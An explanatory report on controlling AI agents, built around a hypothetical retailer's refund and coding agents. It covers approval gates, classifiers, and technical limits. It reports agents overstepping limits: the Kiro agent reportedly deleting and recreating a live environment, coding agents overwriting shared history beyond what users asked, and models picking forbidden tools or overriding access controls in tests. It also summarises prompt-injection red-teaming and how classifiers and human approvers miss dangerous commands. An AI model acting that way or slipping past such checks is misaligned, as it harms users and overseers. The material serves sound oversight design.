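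The second test replayed historical market data with stored AI outputs, some of which Dixon had deliberately degraded. The AI's average share of authority was 17% when its outputs were unreliable and 54% when they were reliable. With unreliable outputs, the policy earned a Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) of 0.99, compared with 0.83 for following the AI completely. With reliable outputs, the policy earned 0.39, compared with 1.56 for following the AI completely, so the firm would have given up much of its risk-adjusted return for protection it didn't need. In another replay, better evidence raised the AI's share from 26% to 76% while the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.54 to slightly below zero. Dixon was testing whether authority responds to evidence, and it did, but these results are weak evidence that the policy improves returns.

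Changing only the AI's stated confidence had no effect on α, which follows from the design. The design is sensible because high confidence alone is a bad reason to give an agent more freedom, though low confidence can be a good reason for it to ask for help, as in Safin and Balta's document office.

The retailer would struggle to use the policy as it stands. It can't pay 54% of a refund, though it could treat α as the share of cases the agent decides alone. Feedback is a bigger problem, because an investor sees investment returns every day, while the retailer may never hear about an overpayment.

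### Taking freedom away

Weber and Taneja require a person to authorise an agent's promotion but make demotion automatic, so that a failing agent doesn't keep its freedom while people discuss what to do. What triggers the demotion matters a great deal. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule that raises authority slowly and cuts it at once if a readiness score falls by more than 0.10 between two readings. The score combines estimates of trust, stability and risk.

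In 100 simulated runs with a sudden deterioration, the fast rule cut authority immediately. A slower comparison rule, which was as slow to cut authority as to raise it, took two intervals longer. When Shihab and colleagues spread the same deterioration over 5 to 20 intervals, the fast rule left authority too high for an average of 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, while the slower rule did so for about ten. A score that drops by 0.05 at every reading never triggers the fast rule, however low it goes. The data were entirely synthetic, but this weakness follows from the rule itself. The obvious remedy is to add a fixed minimum score for each tier.

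The retailer could demote the refund agent whenever the monthly sample of 100 contains two or more errors. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, this rule would cause a false alarm about once in 200 months. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 96% chance of triggering demotion in the first month. At 1%, the chance is only 26% a month, so a slow decline could still cost the retailer several thousand euros before it demotes the agent.

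Some agents should be demoted before they make errors. A new model or tool, a lapsed safeguard or a jump in volume can justify a lower tier until someone has checked the agent again. Using up the error budget, the amount of failure agreed for a period, can justify the same demotion. Podala Narasimha would also hand a problem back to a person when an agent keeps failing to fix it or keeps attempting forbidden actions.

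Organisations probably restrict agents less often than they should, though this is inferred from incentives rather than measured. When a manager restricts an agent, people immediately have to take back work it was visibly saving them, but nobody sees the losses the restriction prevents. The manager is often the one who approved the agent's extra freedom, and has little reason to reconsider while the agent causes no visible trouble.

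The retailer can counter this by making promotions expire. After six months, the refund agent would need approval again unless the head of customer service renewed its tier based on a new sample. The retailer would also need employees who can still approve refunds. Approving 330 refunds a day takes more than 16 hours of work, and if the retailer has moved its refund clerks elsewhere, a demotion will leave customers waiting until somebody restores the old tier.

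## When does human approval catch mistakes?

Demoting an agent sends its decisions back to people, which protects the retailer only if those people notice the bad ones. The usual arrangement is an approval gate, where an action or change waits until a person or an automated check allows it. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, about six in seven people approved a plainly dangerous request, although companies tend to assume that the person at the gate will at least stop requests of that kind.

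### One dangerous command

The test is part of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code used to ask its user for approval before running most commands. Auto mode replaces those requests with a classifier, an AI model that judges each action and blocks it if it looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Before making this mode the default, Anthropic needed to know whether the classifier was at least as safe as a typical user clicking through the requests.

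Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research firm, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission request. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

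Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A company that let a command run only when both the classifier and one of these testers allowed it would stop 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so paying someone to read every request would add about half a percentage point.

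At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too, and a second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If a few commands were repeated many times, one or two of them could account for most of the 110 cases that both the classifier and the testers missed, and all these percentages would be less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests.

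### From the first request to the fiftieth

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people lose attention when they have to approve many mostly harmless actions. Some of the drop may instead reflect who reached 50 requests, since testers who click without reading probably get there sooner. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands at the start of a session.

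In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, because most commands are harmless and someone who read every one closely might approve nearly as many. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, however, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read the plans. They may be rejecting designs they dislike rather than dangers they have spotted, so the figure doesn't show that people catch more mistakes in plans than in individual commands.

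Many users also stop the agent from asking for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. If the retailer's developers do the same, the head of software may believe that a person approves each command when no one has checked one for weeks.

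### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in the result. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. It also decided which commands counted as dangerous, which favours a classifier built around the same idea of danger. An independent repeat using commands Anthropic had never seen would provide stronger evidence than adding another thousand testers.

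The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. The retailer's engineer on call knows which database holds the orders, and she gets the call at night if it disappears. She would probably block more than 13.6%, but how much more can't be estimated from the study. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was watching their work, which should have made them more careful than usual.

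Anthropic tried to answer the objection about realism with sessions from May and June 2026. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But Anthropic's safety software had already flagged all of these sessions for review, so the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions it flagged. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions contain such harm in each mode, and the software flags all 10. If it also flags 149 harmless sessions with manual approval and 407 in auto mode, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes are equally safe. People may also keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

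Outside firms ran two more tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic never saw. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in material it read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded on average with the permission checks off.

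### What the user knows and the classifier doesn't

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to go further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, so the result is compatible with the later study, in which the classifier missed 11% of commands.

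Some of the 52 cases were collected because an Anthropic employee had refused the action at the time, so people working on their own systems did catch overreaching actions. The later study's figure of six extra catches in 1,053 may therefore understate what a person can add at work.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier accepted what looked like permission without checking further, whereas the user would have known what he meant.

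The change that led to the retailer's double refunds could have passed a classifier in the same way. The developer had asked for a faster returns page, and a classifier could reasonably have treated removing a slow step as part of that request. If the agent had asked him whether it could remove the check for earlier refunds, he would probably have said no.

A classifier also has to trade misses against false alarms. Anthropic's starts with a quick filter, told to block when in doubt, which stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of overreaching ones. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter stops, which cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. For its most sensitive systems, a company could replace the second stage with a person. In 1,000 harmless actions, that person would see 85 false alarms instead of four, and after enough of them would be in the same position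 as the testers at their fiftieth request.

Anthropic still recommends that people manually review the agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is consistent with the study, which measured how people handle a long run of small requests and didn't test careful review of one important change.

### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid monitored the flight less well than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its bad advice even when accurate instruments contradicted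 it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

Fatigue and automation bias need different remedies. A shorter queue helps a tired reviewer but does much less for a rested one who approves the agent's request because the last 200 were fine.

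In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies also make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green would have an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes.

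Human review has uses besides catching errors. A customer can appeal to a person, and an employee who handles cases every day learns how the agent behaves. Green's argument concerns government algorithms, many of which only advise an official, so some of his evidence may not apply to agents. But his demand for evidence does apply to the retailer, which has never checked whether its employees catch errors. A supplier could cite his findings as a reason to replace the employee with a classifier, but that would skip Green's first question, which is whether the agent should be doing the job.

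### The outages at Amazon

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending failed for 13 hours in part of mainland China. According to a Financial Times report summarised by GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

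Amazon disputed the newspaper's explanation but not the outage. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, the company said the engineer had broader permissions than expected, while the newspaper's sources said Kiro had acted without human intervention. These accounts are mostly compatible. If both are right, the agent made a bad decision and had the access to carry it out, and no second person had to approve it.

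Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This check has a good chance of working because deleting a whole environment is a rare, major decision that a colleague can understand from one sentence.

Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents within a week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, and that someone had deleted the reference before the meeting the document was written for (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated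 internal wiki. Amazon said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had allowed the engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

The newspaper also reported that Amazon had begun requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeated this as fact, and so did Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, which recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes to critical systems. But *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon says no such rule exists. Other companies therefore shouldn't treat Amazon's example as a reason to adopt one.

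Amazon seems to have tightened its reviews. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers needed two reviewers for a change and had to document it before release. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that the reset covered roughly 335 systems, including those for ordering and payments. The reported rule applied to every change to a critical system, not specifically to engineers who use AI, so Amazon's denial and the reports of a reset can both be accurate.

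Even if the senior sign-off rule had existed, it might not have applied to the March incident, because on Amazon's account the AI tool gave advice and a person acted on it. That person had already considered and accepted the tool's output, which may have been automation bias or a reasonable response to a plausible answer. A senior colleague would have helped only if she knew the wiki was out of date. Requiring review of every change to a critical system at least avoids arguments about whether a change counts as AI-assisted.

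Amazon said in March that it had updated its internal guidance. In October it published engineering guidelines that address incentives more broadly. The company had reportedly set an earlier goal for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*, the new guidelines tell managers to judge engineers by long-term outcomes rather than by how much AI they use, and call counts of code changes and code reviews "deeply flawed" when nobody connects them to results. The article doesn't link the guidelines to the outages, but they are relevant to approvals because an engineer whose manager counts completed reviews has a reason to finish them quickly.

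### Which requests deserve a person

The expected value of one approval is roughly

chance that the request is wrong × share of wrong requests that only the person would stop × loss avoided

For ordinary €40 refunds, of which perhaps 1% are wrong, even a perfect reviewer would save less than her wage.

The monthly deletion of old tables from the customer database is different because a wrong deletion would cost €200,000. Suppose that 1% of the proposed deletions are wrong and that the retailer already has a classifier as good as Anthropic's. An approver who performed like the testers would stop a further 0.57% of the wrong deletions, making each approval worth about €11. If an engineer stopped half of the 11% that the classifier misses, each approval would be worth €110. The value of approval therefore differs about tenfold depending on whether the approver can judge the proposed deletion.

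So the retailer should start by removing human approval where it isn't worth the reviewers' time, and use the time saved to review the few requests that remain. Under its permission table, the refund agent needs approval only for payments above €200 and for unusual cases. Suppose that comes to 200 requests a month, or ten per working day.

Similarly, the developer can approve a five-step plan from the coding agent instead of 60 commands, with one step that reads "remove the check for earlier refunds". Asking for fewer and larger decisions makes sense given how often Claude Code's users reject plans, but a careless approval then lets a whole task through. A plan also protects the retailer only if the agent sticks to it, so the shared platform has to stop any action outside the plan. The agent should stop for approval again just before any irreversible action, even if the plan mentioned it.

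### What the approver needs

Each approval request should state why it needs a decision. An employee who sees only "Approve refund of €320?" has almost no information to judge it by. She can judge it better if the request adds "above the €200 limit, third claim in three months, no photograph, cannot be recovered once paid".

Those facts should come from the order records, not the agent. Anthropic hides the agent's own explanations from its classifier so that a persuasive agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The classifier did worse on overreaching actions when the company added the agent's messages and tool results. People are probably open to the same persuasion. The employee still needs to know what the agent is trying to do, but she should see the facts first.

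The reviewer also needs time. At ten minutes each, 200 requests a month take 33 hours. Those hours have to be in somebody's schedule, since reviewers already run short of time when AI speeds up the work. Anthropic's results are a reason to hand over to a colleague well before the fiftieth consecutive request, though they don't establish a safe number. As with exceptions, an unanswered request should count as refused, or a long queue will lead to many automatic approvals.

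How free employees are to refuse depends largely on what happens when they do. If refusing means an angry customer and a worse score for closing cases, most employees will approve. Auto mode handles refusals better than many offices do. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over the approvals. The retailer could similarly give its employees an option between approving and refusing, such as sending the case back with a request for a photograph. Employees should also be able to say that they can't judge a case, which would hold the payment and pass the case to someone who knows more.

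### Testing the people at the gate

None of this guarantees that employees stay attentive, so the retailer has to measure whether they do. It can plant known errors in the queue, as Weber and Taneja recommend, with the payment disabled so that a wrong approval costs nothing. A planted case might be a claim for an order that never shipped, or one that reuses a photograph another customer sent last month. Employees should know that they will be tested, but not when.

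Ten planted requests a month would be enough to notice a serious decline in the catch rate. Suppose the employees normally catch 80% and the retailer investigates whenever they catch five or fewer. This rule would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the catch rate fell to 40%, the retailer would have an 83% chance of noticing in the first month. The retailer should also count how many good requests the employees refuse, because someone who refuses everything would pass the test.

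Planted cases may improve attention as well as measure it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people looking for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If two of the 200 monthly requests are wrong, planting ten more wrong ones raises their share from 1% to nearly 6%. Searching an image is simpler than judging a refund, so the retailer may see some benefit but shouldn't count on it.

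The head of customer service then has to act on the results without ranking employees, or they will start warning one another about the planted cases. If employees miss most of these cases, she can shorten the queue, improve the information on the screen or give the job to people who know the orders better. If none of that helps, she should stop counting the approvals as a safeguard on the debt card and lower the amount the agent can pay out.

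## Which technical limits should hold when no person is watching?

About 9,800 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly refunds never reach an employee, so only technical limits can stop any that are wrong. The easiest limit to add is a line in the agent's instructions, such as "never refund more than the customer paid", but this makes overpayments rarer without ruling them out.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

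An instruction to a language model makes some outputs more likely than others. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) gave three models 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was one the agent was not permitted to use. In one task, someone claiming to be the finance chief orders a data-analysis agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. Even when told which tools were permitted and that all others were banned, the models chose a forbidden tool in 4%, 11.5% and 37% of tasks. The rate fell to 0% when a proxy, a program between the agent and its tools, hid the forbidden tools and checked every call.

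The 0% result is by design because the proxy blocks such calls whatever the model does. The other percentages probably overstate the problem for a current agent, because the experiment forced the models to pick a tool and stronger models have appeared since.

Instructions also seem to change an agent's answers more than its actions. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested agents on imitations of two systems that companies use to track work. Six data-handling rules in the prompt cut the share of trials in which the final answer disclosed an exact protected value from 27.5% to 3.7%. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials, down from 55.1% without the rules, and forbidden changes went through in 5.5%, down from 8.1%. Adding checks outside the model cut the share of trials with any of these failures from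 57.6% to 0.2%. The researchers work for Redpanda, a data company that uses a fuller version of these checks, and they chose tasks that would usually trigger the checks.

Good instructions are still worth writing. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) notes that a system prompt and the software around a model can cut its measured tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, but classes them as controls that lower the rate of failure. If the retailer achieved a hundredfold reduction with a refund agent that got one case in 100 wrong, it would still pay about one wrong refund a month, of any size the payment service allowed.

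### Identity and permissions

Each agent should log in to business systems with its own identity, so that the retailer can tell the refund agent's payments from the finance team's and cut off one agent without stopping everything else. Checking identity is fast, taking about 0.05 milliseconds out of a median of 1.5 in Uppala's proxy. But the check only establishes which agent is making a request, so it won't stop the refund agent from issuing a wrong refund.

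An agent usually acts for someone else, such as an employee who is serving a customer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) limits the agent to actions that everyone in that chain has the authority to take. An agent handling one customer's claim therefore can't access another customer's account, even if the employee is allowed to serve both.

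Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its job requires. The refund agent needs to read orders and refund the original card, but not to change prices or open payroll files. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) stresses that permission for one step doesn't cover the next, so an agent allowed to read a customer's address isn't automatically allowed to send it to a courier. Podala Narasimha would also have the tools hold passwords and never return them to the agent, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

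Least privilege rules out whole categories of harm, but an agent can still make mistakes within its job. It adds little delay to each action, though someone must decide in advance what the job requires and may get it wrong. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) found that strict permissions can block legitimate variations in how an agent does a task. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested an extreme case in which agents could read records but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change.

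### A policy check outside the model

A policy check is a program that compares each proposed action with written rules before the action takes effect. Sankar and colleagues wrote theirs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They took the policies of simulated retail, airline and telecoms service desks and turned the parts that software could enforce into 45 rules. One rule requires the order to belong to the customer, and another requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange the agent proposes.

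The program takes its facts from the order database and a record of earlier events, so a claim in a message that the customer has agreed has no effect. If a fact is missing, the program refuses the action, which engineers call failing closed.

Without the check, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions that changed records; with it, they carried out none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the program only refused forbidden actions, and to 70.9% when it also reported which rule the agent had broken. The drop to 70.9% was not statistically significant.

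Sankar and colleagues also proved that the program applies the rules as written, but nobody can prove that the rules are the right ones. An AI judge that compared the agents' actions with the full policies still flagged 6.5% of cases with the check and feedback, down from 9.7% without a check. Some of the flagged cases may be the judge's errors, and others may involve requirements that nobody had turned into a rule. The retailer's policy has no rule about photographs, so a perfect policy check would approve every refund for damage, even without proof.

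Policy checks have other blind spots:

- A check on each call can miss harm in the content. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* gives the case of sensitive text that an agent sends to a permitted recipient.
- A check on tools can miss what happens beneath them. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a script may change files without a separate tool call, and proposes enforcing limits in the operating system, where such changes are visible.
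- An action can be right once and wrong twice. Zhou and Zhang describe agents that retry after losing a confirmation, without knowing whether the first attempt worked. For the retailer, that could mean two refunds that each comply with the policy. Sankar and colleagues' program records a one-time action before sending it, so that a retry can't repeat it while the outcome is unknown.

The checks take milliseconds, while a model typically takes between half a second and 30 seconds to respond. Unfinished work is a bigger problem than delay. In Millstone and colleagues' test, the share of tasks that agents completed fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of the drop is explained by the 12 of 71 tasks that included a request the policy was meant to refuse or hold. But agents also completed only 71.7% of the tasks that the policy allowed in a restricted form.

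### Caps and circuit breakers

A cap limits the damage from errors that nobody thought to write a rule about. But under the retailer's €200 cap, several small payments to one customer can still add up to a large one. Tallam describes a support agent that needs approval for large refunds but could pay out the same sum through a series of small credits. Tallam would require approval for any action that pays out value, whichever tool the agent uses. If the retailer applied that rule literally, an employee would have to approve all 10,000 refunds. The retailer could instead keep a running total for each order, across every tool that can move money, and require approval once the total passes €200.

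Podala Narasimha proposes budgets for spending and for the number of actions, changes and model tokens. Podala Narasimha also proposes circuit breakers, which are rules that stop an agent when a pattern suggests trouble, and considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice because they don't require an attacker.

The refund agent normally pays about 14 refunds an hour. If a circuit breaker stopped it at 60 an hour, a loop paying €40 each time would lose at most €2,400, whereas the daily limit alone would allow a loss of €20,000. The breaker would also stop legitimate refunds. If the retailer recalled a faulty kettle and 600 customers claimed on the same day, most of them would have to wait for someone to check the surge and restart the agent.

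### Isolation

Isolation matters more for the coding agent, which writes programs and runs them to see whether they work. It should do this in a sandbox, a closed environment with no route to live systems, so that a faulty script can destroy only the sandbox. Podala Narasimha's sandboxes contain no passwords, have no internet access by default and last for one session.

The sandbox offers no protection once the company moves the code out of it. The change that removed the retailer's double-refund check would have run harmlessly in a sandbox and caused its damage after release. Isolation also slows the work, because starting a sandbox takes time and blocking internet access breaks tools that fetch documentation. Podala Narasimha proposes measuring these delays but gives no figures.

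### Logs, samples and undo

The retailer needs a log to reconstruct what an agent did or reverse it, although a log alone prevents nothing. The shared platform should write the log, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong. Tallam links the entries so that deleting one leaves a visible break. In 2,000 trial deletions, the links alone revealed 88.2%, and adding a separate check of the newest entry revealed them all. Writing entries takes little time, but the retailer also needs someone to read them.

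The monthly sample of 100 refunds is good at revealing common errors, but it has only a 1% chance of including a single large one. Software can check the amounts of all 10,000 refunds by each night comparing the payments on the retailer's bank statement with the prices customers paid. This finds overpayments within a day, but not refunds of the right amount that the customer didn't deserve.

By the time the nightly comparison finds a wrong refund, the money may be gone. The retailer could hold only refunds above €100 for 24 hours, which would leave time to cancel a large wrong one after the comparison. Most customers would notice no delay. Tallam requires explicit authorisation before any irreversible action, but concedes that this leaves the difficult judgement to whoever writes the policy.

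### A €4,000 refund

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle cost "€40,00", and the refund agent misses the comma and tries to pay her €4,000. The policy check stops the payment because the order record shows a price of €40. If the check were down, the €200 cap would stop the payment.

Now suppose the agent reads the price correctly, but the payment supplier has changed its refund tool to take amounts in euros instead of cents. The agent still sends "4000" for a €40 kettle. All the retailer's limits are in cents too, and the payment service doesn't compare refunds with the original charge.

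| Layer | The agent misreads the price | The tool switches to euros |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Passes, since the refund agent is asking | Passes |
| Permissions | Passes, since the agent may pay refunds to the original card | Passes |
| Policy check | Stops the payment | Passes, since 4000 matches the price on record in cents |
| €200 cap | Would stop the payment | Passes, since the stored figure of 20000 now means €20,000 |
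| Daily total of €20,000 | Would pass on a normal day, when refunds come to €13,000 | Passes, since the stored figure now means €2 million |
| Isolation | No effect | No effect |
| Log | Records the attempt | Records "4000", as it always has for this kettle |
| Nightly comparison | Would find the overpayment | Finds it, up to a day late |
| 24-hour hold | Would allow the retailer to cancel | Fails if its threshold is in cents too |

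The second error would affect every refund. With 333 refunds a day averaging €4,000 instead of €40, the retailer could pay out €1.3 million before the nightly comparison.

The retailer could also use Podala Narasimha's design, which stores a digital fingerprint of each tool's description and blocks the tool if the description changes. This would help if the supplier updated the description along with the tool. The retailer could also keep no more than €20,000 in the account that pays refunds. The bank would then refuse the sixth €4,000 payment because the account would be empty, whatever units the retailer's software used.

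### When layers miss the same errors

If two layers each miss 10% of wrong actions, and their misses are independent, both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If a fifth of each layer's misses have a shared cause, 2% of wrong actions get past both layers for the same reason. Each layer misses another 8% independently, so the total is

0.02 + (0.08 × 0.08) = 2.6%

A third layer with the same shared weakness would reduce this only to 2.05%, and no number of similar layers could bring it below 2%. The retailer would gain more from making its two existing layers less alike. If that halved the shared part, the total would be 0.01 + (0.09 × 0.09), or 1.8%.

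Layers often fail for the same reason because they rely on the same model, data or assumption. An AI author and its AI reviewer, for example, may use the same model. If a policy check and a nightly comparison use the same wrong price list, both will approve the wrong refund. The assumption about cents disabled four of the retailer's limits at once. The classifier and the testers in Anthropic's study also missed the same dangerous commands more often than chance would predict.

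The size of the shared part is usually unknown, and the "fifth" above is only an illustration. A company that multiplies its layers' miss rates assumes the shared part is zero.

### Two designs and what their authors tested

Podala Narasimha combines seven technical layers for agents that manage live computer systems. The agent has no direct route to those systems, so every call goes through a gateway. The gateway identifies the agent and the person it is acting for, then checks the tool and the details of the request, because the same tool can make a harmless change or a disastrous one. The gateway holds any call that needs approval. The approval expires and applies only to that exact call, so an employee's approval of a €40 refund can't release one for €4,000. The live system then checks the most important rules again.

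Tallam's design divides control of an agent into five "planes". The reasoning plane allows or blocks actions based on the agent's whole plan and everything it has done so far. The other four (network, identity, endpoint and data) enforce that decision, using controls that companies mostly already have. If one of these four can't do its part, the action normally doesn't go ahead.

The designs differ on where to make decisions. Tallam argues that separate checks, each with partial information, can approve every step of a plan that is harmful as a whole, but concedes that an attacker who controlled the reasoning plane would control every decision. Podala Narasimha repeats rules in two places so that a badly configured gateway isn't enough to cause harm. The retailer can combine the two approaches by using one check that follows each order across all tools and a bank account that limits losses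 if that check fails.

Neither design has been fully tested. The claim that several layers cover each threat is Podala Narasimha's own assessment. Tallam built only the part that makes decisions and simulated the rest. In 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, no agent gained more authority than it should have, and average decision times ranged from about 5 to 15 millionths of a second. These results suggest that the decisions needn't slow an agent down, but they don't show that a complete system would prevent harm. Tallam's design works best if the agent's software reveals its plan before acting, which Tallam says few systems do.

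*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, by Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) at the vendor SuperAgentX, proposes a single policy layer for all of a company's AI systems. It offers a method for evaluating the layer but no results. The policy checks that Sankar, Millstone and Uppala tested have better evidence, though each is only one layer and none of the experiments took place in a working company.

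### Whether more layers make a system less safe

Each layer adds software that can break and rules that someone must keep consistent with those of the other layers. Podala Narasimha lists inconsistent policies and faults in the isolation and policy software among the design's remaining risks. People may also become less careful. If the team lead believes that eight layers protect refunds, she has less reason to worry about waiving reviews. Rasmussen similarly found that people adapt to safety improvements in ways that cancel them.

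The objection is sound when the layers are similar, since the third layer in the calculation above would stop only about 0.6% more of the wrong actions and would need its own upkeep. It is weaker when a layer fails for different reasons from the others. The limit on the bank account, for example, needs no new software and still works if every rule on the platform is wrong.

A company can also test which layers work. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the layers above each control and confirming that the control alone prevents the harm, but has not yet run this test. The retailer can do it on a test copy with invented money. It can send a €4,000 refund through the policy check alone, then the cap alone, and so on, and then repeat the series with the amount in the wrong units. If a layer that should stop the refund lets it through, the retailer should repair or remove that layer and stop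 citing it on the debt card.

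## How can changes be released quickly without skipping safety work?

To release changes quickly, the retailer has to know which earlier test results each change puts out of date. When its engineers send a €4,000 test refund through each limit, they learn how the system behaves that day, but somebody will probably change the system within weeks. Repeating every test after every change would leave little time for other work, but if the engineers never repeated any, their results would describe an older version of the agent.

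### What can change, and which results expire

In August 2026 the US medical device regulator, the FDA (2026), asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices built on generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists six parts of such a device that can change: the underlying model, the prompts, the way it looks up information, the guardrails, the logic that coordinates its steps, and the user interface. These six kinds of change also matter for the refund agent.

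| Change | Example | Earlier results that expire | Results that still count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | All error rates, and all tests of whether a fraudster can deceive the agent | Tests of limits outside the model, such as the €200 cap |
| Instructions | The agent must now ask for a photograph of damage | Error rates for damage claims, and possibly for other claims, because the model reads all its instructions together | Tests of limits outside the model |
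| Tools | The refund tool takes amounts in euros instead of cents | Every test that used the tool, including tests of the limits | Tests of how the agent classifies messages |
| Permissions | The cap rises from €200 to €300 | Tests of the old cap, and the loss estimates on the debt cards | Error rates for refunds up to €200 |
| Data | The retailer loads a new price list | Tests whose correct answers came from the old list, and tests of any check that uses prices | Tests in which prices play no part |
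| Users | The retailer starts selling to businesses | Average error rates for all customers | Error rates for households |

A new model from the supplier is a change even if the retailer has changed nothing, because the old model handled the 3,000 clean refunds. Many medical device makers have the same problem because they rely on another company's AI, which may change after the device goes on sale, as National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* points out. The FDA's paper sets no requirements but raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

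The retailer should ask its supplier for advance notice of new models and for the right to keep the old one while it tests the new one. It can also give the agent the same 50 invented cases every night and investigate if the answers vary more than usual, because the supplier might have made a change without announcing it.

### Authorising changes in advance

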